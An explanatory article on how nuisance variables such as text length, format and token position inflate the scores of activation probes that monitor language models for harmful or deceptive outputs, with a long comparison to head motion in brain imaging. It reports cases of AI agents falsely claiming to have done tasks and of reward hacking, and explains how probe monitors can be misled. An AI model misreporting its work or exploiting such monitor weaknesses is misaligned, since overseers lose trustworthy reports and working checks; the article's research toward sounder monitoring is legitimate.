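# Nuisance variables in language model activations and matched-contrast controls

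## How activations are used to predict harmful outputs, and how a third variable misleads

A language model computes many intermediate values, called activations, to produce each word. Researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, on these activations to detect harmful, deceptive or false outputs. Probes take little compute to run, and Google already uses them on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. But activations also vary with other properties of a text, such as its length or whether it is a bulleted list or a paragraph. If harmful outputs also tend to be longer, a probe can score well by detecting length alone. A property that interferes in this way is called a nuisance variable. One remedy is a matched-contrast control, which tests whether the probe can still distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones when they differ in as little else as possible.

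### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes a token's list a little, using information from the tokens before it, so that the list gradually comes to represent the word's role in the sentence, the topic and what is likely to follow, as well as the word itself. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

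An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies Laguna-XS.2, an open model with 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. A 500-token answer from this model therefore produces 20,000 activations, or about 41 million numbers. Researchers often keep the activations from only one layer, commonly one near the middle, and treat each activation as a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

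### From an activation to a score

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with labels, say 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. They run the texts through the model, save the activations at the chosen layer, and fit a simple classifier to the labels. The usual choice is logistic regression. For an activation h it computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, train with this penalty and then compare the score with a threshold, above which a safeguard can step in.

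The other common recipe needs no fitting at all. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

v = mean(h over positives) − mean(h over negatives)

The result is a direction v in activation space, and projecting a new activation h onto it gives the score, v · h / ‖v‖. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, built such directions to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the intended task. Judge models graded each example from 0 to 5 on qualities such as how clearly the model reasoned about exploits. Beigi and colleagues then subtracted the average activation for grades of 0 and 1 from the average for grades of 4 and 5, dropping the examples in between.

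Logistic regression and the difference of means use only the activations and their labels, with no definition of harm or of an exploit. Logistic regression finds whatever weights separate examples labeled 1 from those labeled 0. The difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, whether or not it relates to harm or exploits.

An answer has many tokens but needs a single classification, so a pooling rule reduces the per-token values to one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compare several rules, including the mean over all tokens, the maximum, and the last token alone. They pool the activations and then score the result, while other researchers score each token and then pool the scores.

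The standard measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. It is therefore useful for comparing probes but less useful for running one, because a working monitor needs a threshold and most of the text it checks is harmless. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore also report recall, the share of positives that a probe catches, at a threshold where 1% of negatives set off a false alarm.

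### Detecting a behaviour and predicting one

A probe can be used to detect a behaviour in existing text, or to predict it from activations that the model computed before the behaviour took place. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step plans, some of which end in an unethical act, defines the difference formally in terms of the first openly unethical step, k†. A detection monitor has access to the whole sequence of steps, while a prediction monitor has access only to the steps before k†.

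*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent use of a probe to detect false reports by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The researchers gave agents everyday chores in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice that seemed to come from an authority. They then compared what each agent told the user with the log of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. An automated judge labels a report as falsification if it makes an explicit claim that is inconsistent with the log. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic probe on layer 27 of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, used it to score each token the agent had written, and kept the highest score in each run. The AUROC was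 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, all by Gemini models.

The probe misses many positive runs when few false alarms are allowed. When Zhang and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 positive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all of them. With so few positives, each of these figures depends on a handful of runs. The two rates also have different units, since false alarms are counted per turn and catches per run. Gemini wrote the false reports, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe therefore uses only a second model's representation of the text and has no access to Gemini's activations.

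In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict harmful answers from seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probes, small neural networks that combine several layers, received activations from the prompt and the chain of thought, before the final answer was written. On the WildGuardTest test set, the AUROC averaged 0.925 with maximum pooling and 0.913 with mean pooling, across 28 combinations of model and training data. It fell to 0.720 when the probes used only the last token.

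Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, had earlier obtained a similar result with a plain logistic probe. On three sets of harmful requests, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 69 and 74 out of 100. The best monitor based on the text of the chain of thought scored between 52 and 65. Because every request was harmful, the probe had to distinguish compliance from refusal rather than just detect harmful requests. Chan and colleagues also tested human annotators and found that those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Later interviews suggested that the annotators who had studied examples relied on surface cues, including the length of the chain of thought. A probe can pick up the same cue, and Chan and colleagues caution that the link between activations and outcome may be correlation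 without causation.

The meaning of a probe's score depends on when the activations are taken. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes them before the model writes its first token, when it has only processed the request, and trains a logistic probe on labelled harmful and benign samples. Unless the data include many harmful requests that the model refuses, a good score doesn't show whether the probe is predicting a harmful answer or just detecting a harmful request. *PreAct-Bench* avoids part of this problem by giving each task an ethical and an unethical version and cutting off the unethical one before its first overtly unethical step. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B then reaches an F1 of 0.774, compared with 0.907 for people. Labelling every plan unethical would score 0.667, so the probe does only modestly better than a method that uses no information about the plans.

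A method can have a high AUROC even if it detects a failure only after it has happened. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied answers in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. The paper included a rule that raises an alarm when an answer reaches that limit. The rule's AUROC was about 0.999 on three open models, and on two of them it was higher than that of any trained probe. But the rule never gave advance warning, because it raises the alarm only after the loop has used all the available tokens. It scores well because length is almost part of the definition of this failure. Harmfulness is not tied to length this closely, but a weaker association with length is still enough to mislead.

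### The two links of a nuisance variable

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) defines a nuisance as an attribute that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. For example, if the target is a reviewer's opinion of the service, their opinion of the food is a nuisance. A nuisance can create a false signal in a probe only if it both changes the activations and correlates with the outcome.

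A third variable can inflate a probe's AUROC only if it is linked to both the activations and the outcome. Harmful answers might cluster on weekends, but a probe can't use the day if the activations don't encode it. Long answers might get different scores from short ones, but if they are equally common among harmful and harmless answers, length shifts the scores of both groups alike. This adds scatter and may lower the AUROC, but it can't make an uninformative probe appear predictive.

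Length easily meets the condition on activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used an agent's activations to predict how long its run had gone on, with an R² of up to 0.98, meaning the activations accounted for up to 98% of the variation in length. How strongly length is linked to the outcome depends on the data, and a small invented example shows how large an effect this link can have.

In a hypothetical dataset, 80 of 100 harmful answers are long, as are 20 of 100 harmless answers. A score based only on length is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. Pairing each harmful answer with each harmless one gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs.

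| | 20 long harmless answers | 80 short harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 long harmful answers | 1,600 ties | 6,400 ranked correctly |
| 20 short harmful answers | 400 ranked wrongly | 1,600 ties |

The score ranks 64% of the pairs correctly and 4% wrongly, and it ties on 32%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. A probe with that AUROC would look like a fairly good harm detector, but this one predicts harm only through harm's association with length. More generally, if a share p of the harmful answers and a share q of the harmless ones are long, the AUROC is 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

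A researcher can build such a score by accident. Suppose harm has no effect on the activations, and length adds a fixed vector u to the activation of every long answer. If 80% of harmful answers and 20% of harmless answers are long, the average activation contains 0.8u for harmful answers and 0.2u for harmless ones. The difference is 0.6u, a pure length direction that the researcher will label "harm". If harm also adds its own vector a, the same method gives a + 0.6u, and the AUROC doesn't show how much of that direction comes from harm and how much from length.

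The third variable need not be visible in the text. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If every run is scored by the failure rate of its task, without looking at the run itself, the AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, which matches the formula for shares of 0.9 and 0.1. A stratified evaluation would show that the score does no better than chance between two runs of the same task. On a collection of 80,036 runs, a score of this type reached an AUROC of 0.945, higher than many published predictors of agent failure, which have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

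### What a good score can support

People cite a high AUROC as evidence for three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the probe's score predicts the outcome in the dataset tested. A stronger claim is that it will also predict the outcome in other data. The strongest is that the model represents the property the probe is named after, so that a high score means, for example, that the model represents its own statement as false.

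A score that depends on a nuisance variable can still predict harmful answers from the source it was tested on. The length score ranks harmful answers above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.80, and someone who only receives answers from that source could use it.

A nuisance variable is more likely to undermine the claim about other data. If half of the harmful and half of the harmless answers in a new collection are long, the formula gives the length score an AUROC of 0.5. If the original shares of long answers are swapped between the harmful and harmless groups, it gives 0.2. Real probes show drops of this size. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained seven probes on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and obtained AUROCs from 0.817 to 0.960 on its test set, but from 0.307 to 0.875 on another dataset, Aegis. A value of 0.307 means that harmful cases mostly ranked below harmless ones. A nuisance variable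 whose association with harm had reversed would produce this result, though other differences between the datasets could as well. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained only on short inputs did poorly on long ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful, and that a threshold from one dataset did not transfer to another.

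Even a perfect AUROC is little evidence of what the model represents. *Decodability Is Not Validity* demonstrates this with a target T and a nuisance N, each either 0 or 1. One score equals T, and the other equals T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. Because α is less than 1, both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Yet the second score rises by α when N changes from 0 to 1, even if T stays the same. N need not be correlated with T. Its link to the activations is enough to make the score measure something other than what its name implies, which distorts comparisons of average scores between groups that differ in N.

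Work on evaluation awareness, or whether a model registers that it is being tested, has run into this problem. Researchers commonly train probes for it by contrasting benchmark questions with casual requests, which also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) finds that probes reach nearly 100% accuracy on this contrast through format alone, even when the two sets are matched for length. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has seen test questions in training, concludes more generally that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, because a sufficiently flexible probe can recover anything computable from the input.

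Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the claim, and causal diagrams can help to decide. Task difficulty is the variable to measure when choosing which tasks should get computing time. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved an average of 162 tasks by favouring those with good odds of success for the tokens they used, compared with 53 by taking the tasks in turn. But difficulty is a nuisance variable when deciding whether to stop a run already under way, because a task's difficulty is the same in the runs that will succeed and the runs that will fail.

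## The parallel case of head motion in psychiatric brain imaging

Head motion was a nuisance variable in psychiatric brain imaging for years before researchers took its effect seriously. Slight head movements change the signals that a scanner records, and children and many psychiatric patients move more than healthy adults do. Researchers therefore mistook some differences in movement for differences in the brain. Once they noticed, they tried regression, matching and exclusion, which are close to the controls now used for probes. They could check each method against measured head motion.

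### What functional connectivity measures

A functional MRI scanner takes an image of the whole brain every few seconds. Each image is made up of small cubes called voxels, often about 3 mm wide. A voxel's brightness depends on the oxygen in the blood there, which changes when nearby neurons become more active. In a six-minute scan with an image every three seconds, each voxel gives about 120 values.

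Functional connectivity is the correlation between two such series of values, each usually averaged over a small region. If the signals from two regions rise and fall together while a person rests, researchers infer that the regions work together. They call a set of regions with strongly correlated signals a network. The default network, which features in much of this research, includes areas near the midline at the front and back of the brain and areas on both sides.

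The calculation assumes that a voxel holds the same piece of brain throughout the scan. *Considerations for MRI study design and implementation in pediatric and clinical populations* explains that a shift of only half a voxel mixes signals from two parts of the brain. Software can realign the images afterwards, but this doesn't undo all the brightness changes the movement caused. The remaining disturbance is similar in neighbouring voxels and less similar in distant ones.

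A simplified model shows why distance matters. Suppose the true signals of two regions have correlation r. Movement adds noise to both, unrelated to brain activity, with v times the variance of the true signal. If the noise in the two regions has correlation c, then

measured correlation = (r + v·c) / (1 + v)

With r = 0.5 and v = 0.25, a nearby pair and a distant pair might look like this:

| | True correlation | Correlation of the noise | Measured correlation |
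|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby regions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Distant regions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

Movement raises the measured correlation when c is greater than r and lowers it when c is less than r. Movement makes the short connection look stronger than the long one, although they are equally strong in the brain.

To measure movement, software estimates six numbers for each image: the head's position along three axes and its rotation about them. Framewise displacement (FD) adds up the changes in these numbers from one image to the next. Tomasi and Volkow (2023), in *Brain motion networks predict head motion during rest- and task-fMRI*, use the standard form:

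FD = |Δx| + |Δy| + |Δz| + 50 mm × (|Δα| + |Δβ| + |Δγ|)

The rotations are in radians, and multiplying them by 50 mm converts them to distances on the surface of a sphere with that radius, which approximates the head. If a head slides by 0.1 mm and nods by 0.1 degrees, the slide contributes 0.1 mm and the nod 0.087 mm, for an FD of about 0.19 mm. Researchers often discard images with an FD above 0.5 mm, or above 0.2 mm under a stricter cutoff.

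### How researchers established the problem

By 1996 researchers knew that movement could distort scans of people performing tasks. But according to *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016), the effect of movement on functional connectivity went unexplored for 16 years after functional connectivity was discovered. Then three groups reported it almost simultaneously.

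Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), in *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, analysed scans of 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 30. Foam pillows and clamps had restrained the participants' heads, and the usual data processing had included regressing out the six head-motion parameters. They sorted the participants into ten groups of 100 by how much their heads moved. The average shift from one image to the next, not counting rotation, was 0.027 mm in the group that moved least and 0.100 mm in the group that moved most.

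People who moved more had weaker connectivity within the default network (r = −0.18) and within the frontoparietal control network, another set of widely separated regions (r = −0.16). They had slightly stronger connectivity among neighbouring voxels (r = 0.09) and between the left and right motor areas (r = 0.07). Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the motor areas, though far apart, may be an exception because head movement can affect both sides symmetrically.

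A correlation of −0.18 means that movement accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people, but that can still be enough to produce an apparent difference between groups. Van Dijk and colleagues compared the two middle groups, whose average shifts were 0.044 and 0.048 mm, a gap of less than 1/700 of a voxel's width. The groups were similar in age and sex, but the map of differences between them resembled the default network. If one group had been patients, the map would have looked like evidence of an effect of their illness.

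In *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks*, Power, Barnes and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in children, adolescents and adults without a diagnosis. Head movement weakened many long-distance correlations and strengthened many short-distance ones, even after realignment and regression. The result led the group to revise its earlier conclusions about brain development.

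According to The Transmitter's *Movement during brain scans may lead to spurious patterns*, Steve Petersen's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis had reported that brain connectivity changes dramatically between childhood and adulthood. For a later study of people aged 7 to 30, an unusually careful colleague kept only participants who had moved very little, and the children's patterns then looked much like the adults'. Petersen recalls that the group tried every other explanation before accepting that movement had tainted the earlier study.

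*Impact of In-Scanner Head Motion on Multiple Measures of Functional Connectivity* (Satterthwaite, Wolf and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 456 children and adolescents and to several other measures of connectivity. Movement matters especially at these ages because younger children move more, so a study of how the brain changes with age can easily mistake differences in movement for differences in the brain.

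### Which findings changed

The main claim that head motion undermined was that short-range connections begin strong and weaken during childhood, while long-range connections begin weak and strengthen. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on developing brain networks, describes this as the most widely reproduced developmental result in functional connectivity. It presumably kept replicating because the younger participants moved more in study after study. When Petersen's group corrected several of its own datasets for movement, the pattern usually disappeared.

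Some studies of autism had reported excessive short-range and weak long-range connectivity. Extra head movement would produce the same pattern in a group whose brains did not differ. The new analyses cast doubt on these findings without refuting them. Damien Fair, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health and Science University, told The Transmitter that movement would weaken some results, but that whether it would eliminate them was an open question.

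At least one finding weakened but did not disappear after adjustment for head motion. Van Dijk and colleagues re-examined a study from their own laboratory that had found weaker connectivity in older adults than in younger ones. The older group had moved more than the younger group (0.28 mm versus 0.19 mm on the measure used at the time). For one central pair of regions, adjusting for movement reduced the correlation between age and connectivity from 0.71 to 0.54.

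The original ageing study had also included a control that now looked inadequate. Its researchers had found no difference between the age groups in local correlations within the visual system, and had taken this as evidence against a general artifact. But movement strengthens local correlations while weakening distant ones, so finding no local reduction was poor evidence that movement had not affected the distant ones. A similar mistake is possible with probes, because length may affect scores along one direction in activation space even if it has no effect along another.

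### Regressing out movement and deleting frames

The most common correction is regression within each scan. Software predicts each voxel's values from the measured head movement and keeps what is left over. Van Dijk and Power both found their effects after applying this correction, so it leaves some distortion behind. To see how much remains, researchers now correlate the strength of each connection with each person's average movement. *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* uses this check and adjusts it for age and sex.

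More elaborate cleaning can fail the same check. *Systematic evaluation of head motion on resting‐state functional connectivity MRI* examined newborn scans cleaned with ICA-FIX, a program that splits a scan into components and removes those that look like noise. Babies with a higher FD still had weaker connectivity, with correlations of −0.16 in the motor network, −0.29 in the visual network and −0.39 in the auditory network.

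The leftover distortion may arise partly because a single movement score describes the whole head. When a head rotates, points far from the pivot travel further than points close to it. *Voxel-Wise Motion Artifacts in Population-Level Whole-Brain Connectivity Analysis of Resting-State fMRI* (Spisák, Jakab and colleagues, 2014) used scans from 184 people, 79 of them with autism, and found that displacement varied greatly between brain regions and between people. Adding this local information to the regression within each scan brought no significant improvement, but adding it to the comparison between groups reduced false differences. A difference between the autistic and control groups remained.

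Scrubbing, a blunter method, deletes the worst images. Petersen's group wrote software that removes an image when a head movement coincides with a sudden jump in the signal. In the newborn study, scrubbing minimized the association between movement and connectivity in the researchers' own scans. Petersen's group lost up to 25% of its images, and it began asking children with autism to return for scans of 15 or 20 minutes because the usual five to eight were probably too short.

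Scrubbing can also create differences between the groups. If autistic children move more, the software deletes more of their images, and a correlation calculated from fewer images is noisier and more likely to be extreme by chance. Randy Buckner, one of Van Dijk's co-authors, told The Transmitter that scrubbing needed further study for this reason.

*Motion impact score*, a more recent paper, observes that cleaning algorithms still do not remove all of the bias. It scores a particular association between a trait and connectivity, which is more useful than rating a dataset as a whole. The same leftover movement might barely affect one association and account for most of another, depending on how closely each trait is related to movement.

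### Adjusting, matching and excluding people

Researchers can also correct for movement when they compare people by adding each person's average FD to the statistical model. Kashyap, Eng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Individual-fMRI-approaches reveal cerebellum and visual communities to be functionally connected*, a small study of obsessive-compulsive disorder that compared 20 patients with 22 healthy people across 116 brain regions (6,670 possible connections). A conventional analysis found no differences between the groups. The researchers then estimated the signal shared by members of each group, subtracted it from every scan, and found 83 connections that differed.

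Everyone in the study had an average FD below 0.2 mm, and the main results held when the researchers adjusted for it. This is some evidence against movement as the explanation, though the groups in Van Dijk's study also differed at far smaller displacements. Adjusting for FD tested only movement, and other choices in the analysis mattered more. The key findings did not reappear when Kashyap and colleagues removed the average signal of the whole brain, a common but disputed step that can create spurious negative correlations. They had also estimated the common signal separately for patients and controls, so the subtraction differed between the groups and might have contributed to the differences in the results.

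Matching avoids the need to model how movement affects connectivity, but the match may have to be very close. *Resting State Functional Connectivity of the Lateral and Medial Hypothalamus*, a study of cocaine dependence, found no significant difference in FD between users and controls (p = 0.72). This rules out a large imbalance but does not show that the groups moved equally, and in Van Dijk's much larger sample a gap of 0.004 mm was enough to produce a convincing map.

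The last option is to exclude people who move too much, which changes who is in the study. *Limits to the generalizability* examined the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large American project that follows children as they grow up. In that study, 4,356 participants had enough good data with an average FD of 0.15 mm or less, and 7,437 did not. Those who remained were more often girls and more often non-Hispanic white, and their parents were more likely to be married, had more education and earned more. Each shift was modest, with odds ratios between 1.32 and 1.42, but they all affected the same sample.

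In a small study, excluding people who moved too much can leave too few for a clear answer. *Using Dual Regression to Investigate Network Shape and Amplitude* (Nickerson, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reported differences between people with schizophrenia and healthy controls that disappeared under a strict limit on head movement. But the limit also reduced the groups from 14 and 12 people to 9 each. The differences may have come from movement, or may have been real but too small to detect with 18 people.

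Combining methods does not guarantee that the effects of head motion are removed either. *Longitudinal maturation of resting state networks* describes a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in which researchers trained children in a mock scanner, excluded those who moved most, and cleaned the scans with a program that Parkes and colleagues had recommended in an earlier comparison. Connectivity still correlated with movement, which the researchers attributed to how much the children, many of whom had ADHD, moved.

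### When movement is part of the difference

Some head movement may reflect the brain differences that researchers want to study, but all of these corrections treat it as contamination. In 42 people scanned on two separate days, Van Dijk and colleagues found that movement on one day correlated with movement on the other (r = 0.57). *Children's Head Motion During fMRI Tasks is Heritable and Stable over Time* reports that the tendency to move is also partly inherited. In its samples, movement was related to age but not to symptoms of ADHD, so the assumption that patients move more needs checking in each study.

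If restless people move in every scan, the resulting distortion will make their connectivity look like a reliable, even heritable, trait. Van Dijk and colleagues tested this by correlating people's connectivity between two days, before and after adjusting for movement. For the default network the correlation was 0.61 before and 0.68 after, and for the other three measures it changed by at most 0.04. Movement therefore does not explain most of the stable differences in connectivity between people.

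Brain differences may also cause the movement. Tomasi and Volkow describe earlier research in which people who moved little had stronger connectivity between distant parts of the default network than people who moved a lot. But when the same person moved more in one session than in another, connectivity did not differ. If the effect were purely measurement error, it should have appeared in both comparisons. The difference between people looks more like a lasting feature of their brains, which perhaps helps some of them lie still.

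Tomasi and Volkow then tried to predict movement from connectivity in 414 healthy adults, all of whom had moved very little. The correlation between predicted and actual head displacement was above 0.59. Tightening the limit for deleting images from 0.5 to 0.2 mm did not change the accuracy. The predictions also worked in 1,422 people from another project, but not in simulated scans that contained each person's head movements and no brain activity. Tomasi and Volkow conclude that the connectivity may partly reflect the brain's effort to suppress movement.

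The simulation is only suggestive, because it shifted a single image around and left out other ways in which movement disturbs a scanner's signal. *Combining Prospective Acquisition CorrEction (PACE) with retrospective correction to reduce motion artifacts* supports the same conclusion. It found that connectivity in the brain areas for movement and touch correlated with head motion, and that the correlation grew after the researchers regressed out movement and deleted images. If the correlation were purely an artifact, this cleaning should have weakened it.

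If this is right, fully correcting for head motion will sometimes remove a real difference. Suppose weak connectivity in some network makes people both impulsive and restless. Comparing impulsive and calm people who move equally would then hide part of the effect the researchers were looking for. Measuring movement more precisely cannot settle how much to correct, because that depends on what causes what.

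### Chance findings and systematic bias

Head motion is a different kind of problem from the best-known error in brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels with a statistically significant response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) traces the error to a failure to correct for the number of tests. If researchers test 50,000 voxels at a threshold that noise passes one time in a thousand, about 50 voxels will pass even when none is responding.

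A second scan of the salmon would produce a different set of active voxels, and a stricter threshold would remove nearly all of them. More data also shrinks the apparent size of a chance effect towards zero. Head motion, by contrast, pushes the results in the same direction every time, so more data does not make its effect disappear.

Suppose movement adds a false difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two otherwise identical groups. With n people in each group, the expected difference is 0.1 × √(n/2) standard errors, and researchers usually call a result significant at about 2. With 100 people per group, the expected difference is 0.7 standard errors, so it will often go unnoticed. With 1,000 it is 2.2, and with 10,000 it is 7.1, which would make it seem nearly certain that the groups differ. Van Dijk and colleagues warned that large samples may be especially vulnerable for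 this reason, and Petersen also said that the artifact persists however many people take part.

Méloux and colleagues argue that research on the internals of AI systems also produces false findings like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon study. They took BERT, a language model from 2018, replaced its trained weights with random ones, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the averaged activations could still distinguish positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

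This result is more like head motion than the salmon. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in favourable reviews. More reviews would only make the probe's success more certain. Méloux and colleagues say that the problem in AI goes beyond uncorrected tests. As a minimum, they propose comparing each result with the same analysis of a randomised network. In their probing experiments, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. A probe can pass this test and still depend on a nuisance variable, since a trained model may encode the length or language of a text much better than a random one does.

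### How far the comparison with language models holds

Head motion and text length mislead researchers in the same way: each can differ between the groups being compared and also affect the measurements. Both are easy to measure. Imaging software already estimated head position to realign the images, and language model software routinely counts tokens. But for 16 years, imaging researchers did not compare their head position estimates with the results they were publishing.

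The comparison is weaker on the physical side. Head motion corrupts the measurement of a true brain signal, which a perfect correction would recover. Software can record a model's activations exactly, so if they change with the length of the text, the model really did compute something different, and there is no truer signal to recover. Every nuisance variable in a language model is therefore closer to the part of head motion that reflects real brain activity. Cleaning the data cannot show whether a difference in activations has anything to do with harm.

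Researchers who study language models have a large advantage over imaging researchers in what they can vary. They can shorten a prompt, translate it or turn its bullet points into a paragraph, then run the same model again with no memory of the first attempt. Imaging researchers cannot scan the same child once with autism and once without. The closest they can come is to make the same people lie stiller, which can change what they want to measure. In *Behavioral interventions for reducing head motion during MRI scans in children*, 24 children aged 5 to 15 moved less while watching a cartoon than while looking at a cross, with most of the benefit among the younger ones. But the cartoon also altered their functional connectivity, so the researchers could not treat those scans as equivalent to scans at rest. Rewriting a prompt carries a similar risk, because shortening a request may slightly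 change its meaning, but the researcher can read both versions and try again if it has.

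## Sequence length and token position

A token's activation depends on its position in the text as well as its meaning. Long texts have positions that short ones lack, so any information about position in the activations can also reveal length. Pooling can also make the pooled result depend on length, even when the individual activations contain no information about it.

### How position enters an activation

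A layer brings in information from other tokens through attention. For each token it updates, the layer computes a relevance score for every available token, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the tokens' contributions. This sum ignores word order, so designers usually supply the order through a positional encoding. Absolute encoding adds a different vector for each position to the activations before the first layer. Rotary encoding, which most current open models use, instead rotates the vectors used to compute the relevance scores by an angle that grows with position. This makes the scores depend on the distance between two tokens without adding a position vector to the activations.

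Activations can encode a token's position even in a model without positional encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a probe could recover a token's absolute position from the hidden layers of such models, and that this information built up over the first few layers. In a causal language model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the number of available tokens grows by one at each step. The researchers conjecture that attention lets the model estimate this number.

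Suppose every text begins with a special start token, and an attention head gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones. If the start token contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, the head's output at position i is 1/i, which is 0.1 at the 10th token and 0.01 at the 100th, so the output encodes position. *StableMask* (2024) proves that, with a modified form of attention, the first layer can recover exact positions even without a start token. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

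The first token is unusual because it can attend only to itself. Its activation is therefore the same whatever text follows, and if every text opens with the same start token, that activation is identical across the dataset. In many models it is also far larger than the activations of later tokens.

Attention to any single token, even a relevant one, also weakens as the text grows, unless the model has learned to compensate. Suppose one earlier token has a relevance score of 5 and the others have 0. Its attention weight among n tokens is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1), which is 0.60 for 100 tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.015 for 10,000.

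Spreading attention over more tokens can also change an activation's norm, or overall size. If the tokens' contributions vary independently around zero, averaging n of them shrinks the result by a factor of √n. Attention spread evenly over all the tokens so far would then add a vector ten times smaller at position 1,000 than at position 10. Real attention is rarely so even, and models rescale their activations between steps, so the actual change has to be measured. The norm matters because the term w · h in a linear probe's score doubles if the activation h doubles in size without changing direction.

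### How well probes can decode position

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of one model that differ in their positional encoding. The model is an encoder, which processes text in both directions and does not generate it. Probes predicted each token's position in a 512-token text from the token's activation. With absolute encoding, R² was 0.99 in the earliest layers and 0.82 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 0.3 in the last. The researchers attribute part of this drop to the training task, which is to fill in hidden words. With rotary encoding, R² never rose above 0.32.

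*P-Transformer* (2022) found a similar decline with depth in translation models. Probes identified a word's position very accurately in layers 1 to 3, but the top layer of a model that translated whole documents contained almost no information about absolute position. The same kind of model did preserve this information on a medium-sized dataset. The choice of layer can therefore determine how much position information is available to a harm probe.

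The low figures for rotary encoding come from encoders, so they offer little reassurance about models that generate text. In a model that generates text, the number of tokens available to attend to grows with each position, which reveals the position. Encoders lack this cue because they attend in both directions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted run length almost perfectly from a model that generates text, but an agent's activations may also reflect how far its task has progressed, so this result does not isolate token position.

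### What each pooling rule adds

Suppose a probe's token scores are pure noise, independent of position and of harm. Taking the maximum still makes long texts score higher, because they have more chances to produce an extreme value. For independent scores from a normal distribution, the effect looks like this:

| Tokens in the text | Average maximum, in standard deviations | Chance of passing a threshold that 1 token in 10,000 passes |
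|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 63% |

When each text is scored by its highest token score, a difference in length alone can raise the AUROC. If every harmful answer has 300 tokens, every harmless one has 100, and token scores are independent and unrelated to harm, the highest of the 400 scores in a pair is equally likely to fall on any token. It falls in the harmful answer with probability 300/400, so the AUROC is 0.75. In practice, neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so a text has fewer independent scores than tokens and the effect is weaker.

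Averaging scores over tokens dilutes the signal from a short passage as the text gets longer. If a ten-token harmful passage scores 5 per token and everything else scores 0, the mean is 0.5 in a 100-token text and 0.05 in a 1,000-token text. Mean activations can also encode length. If a text of n tokens includes a start token whose activation is always s, that token adds s/n to the mean, and a probe can recover n from the size of that contribution.

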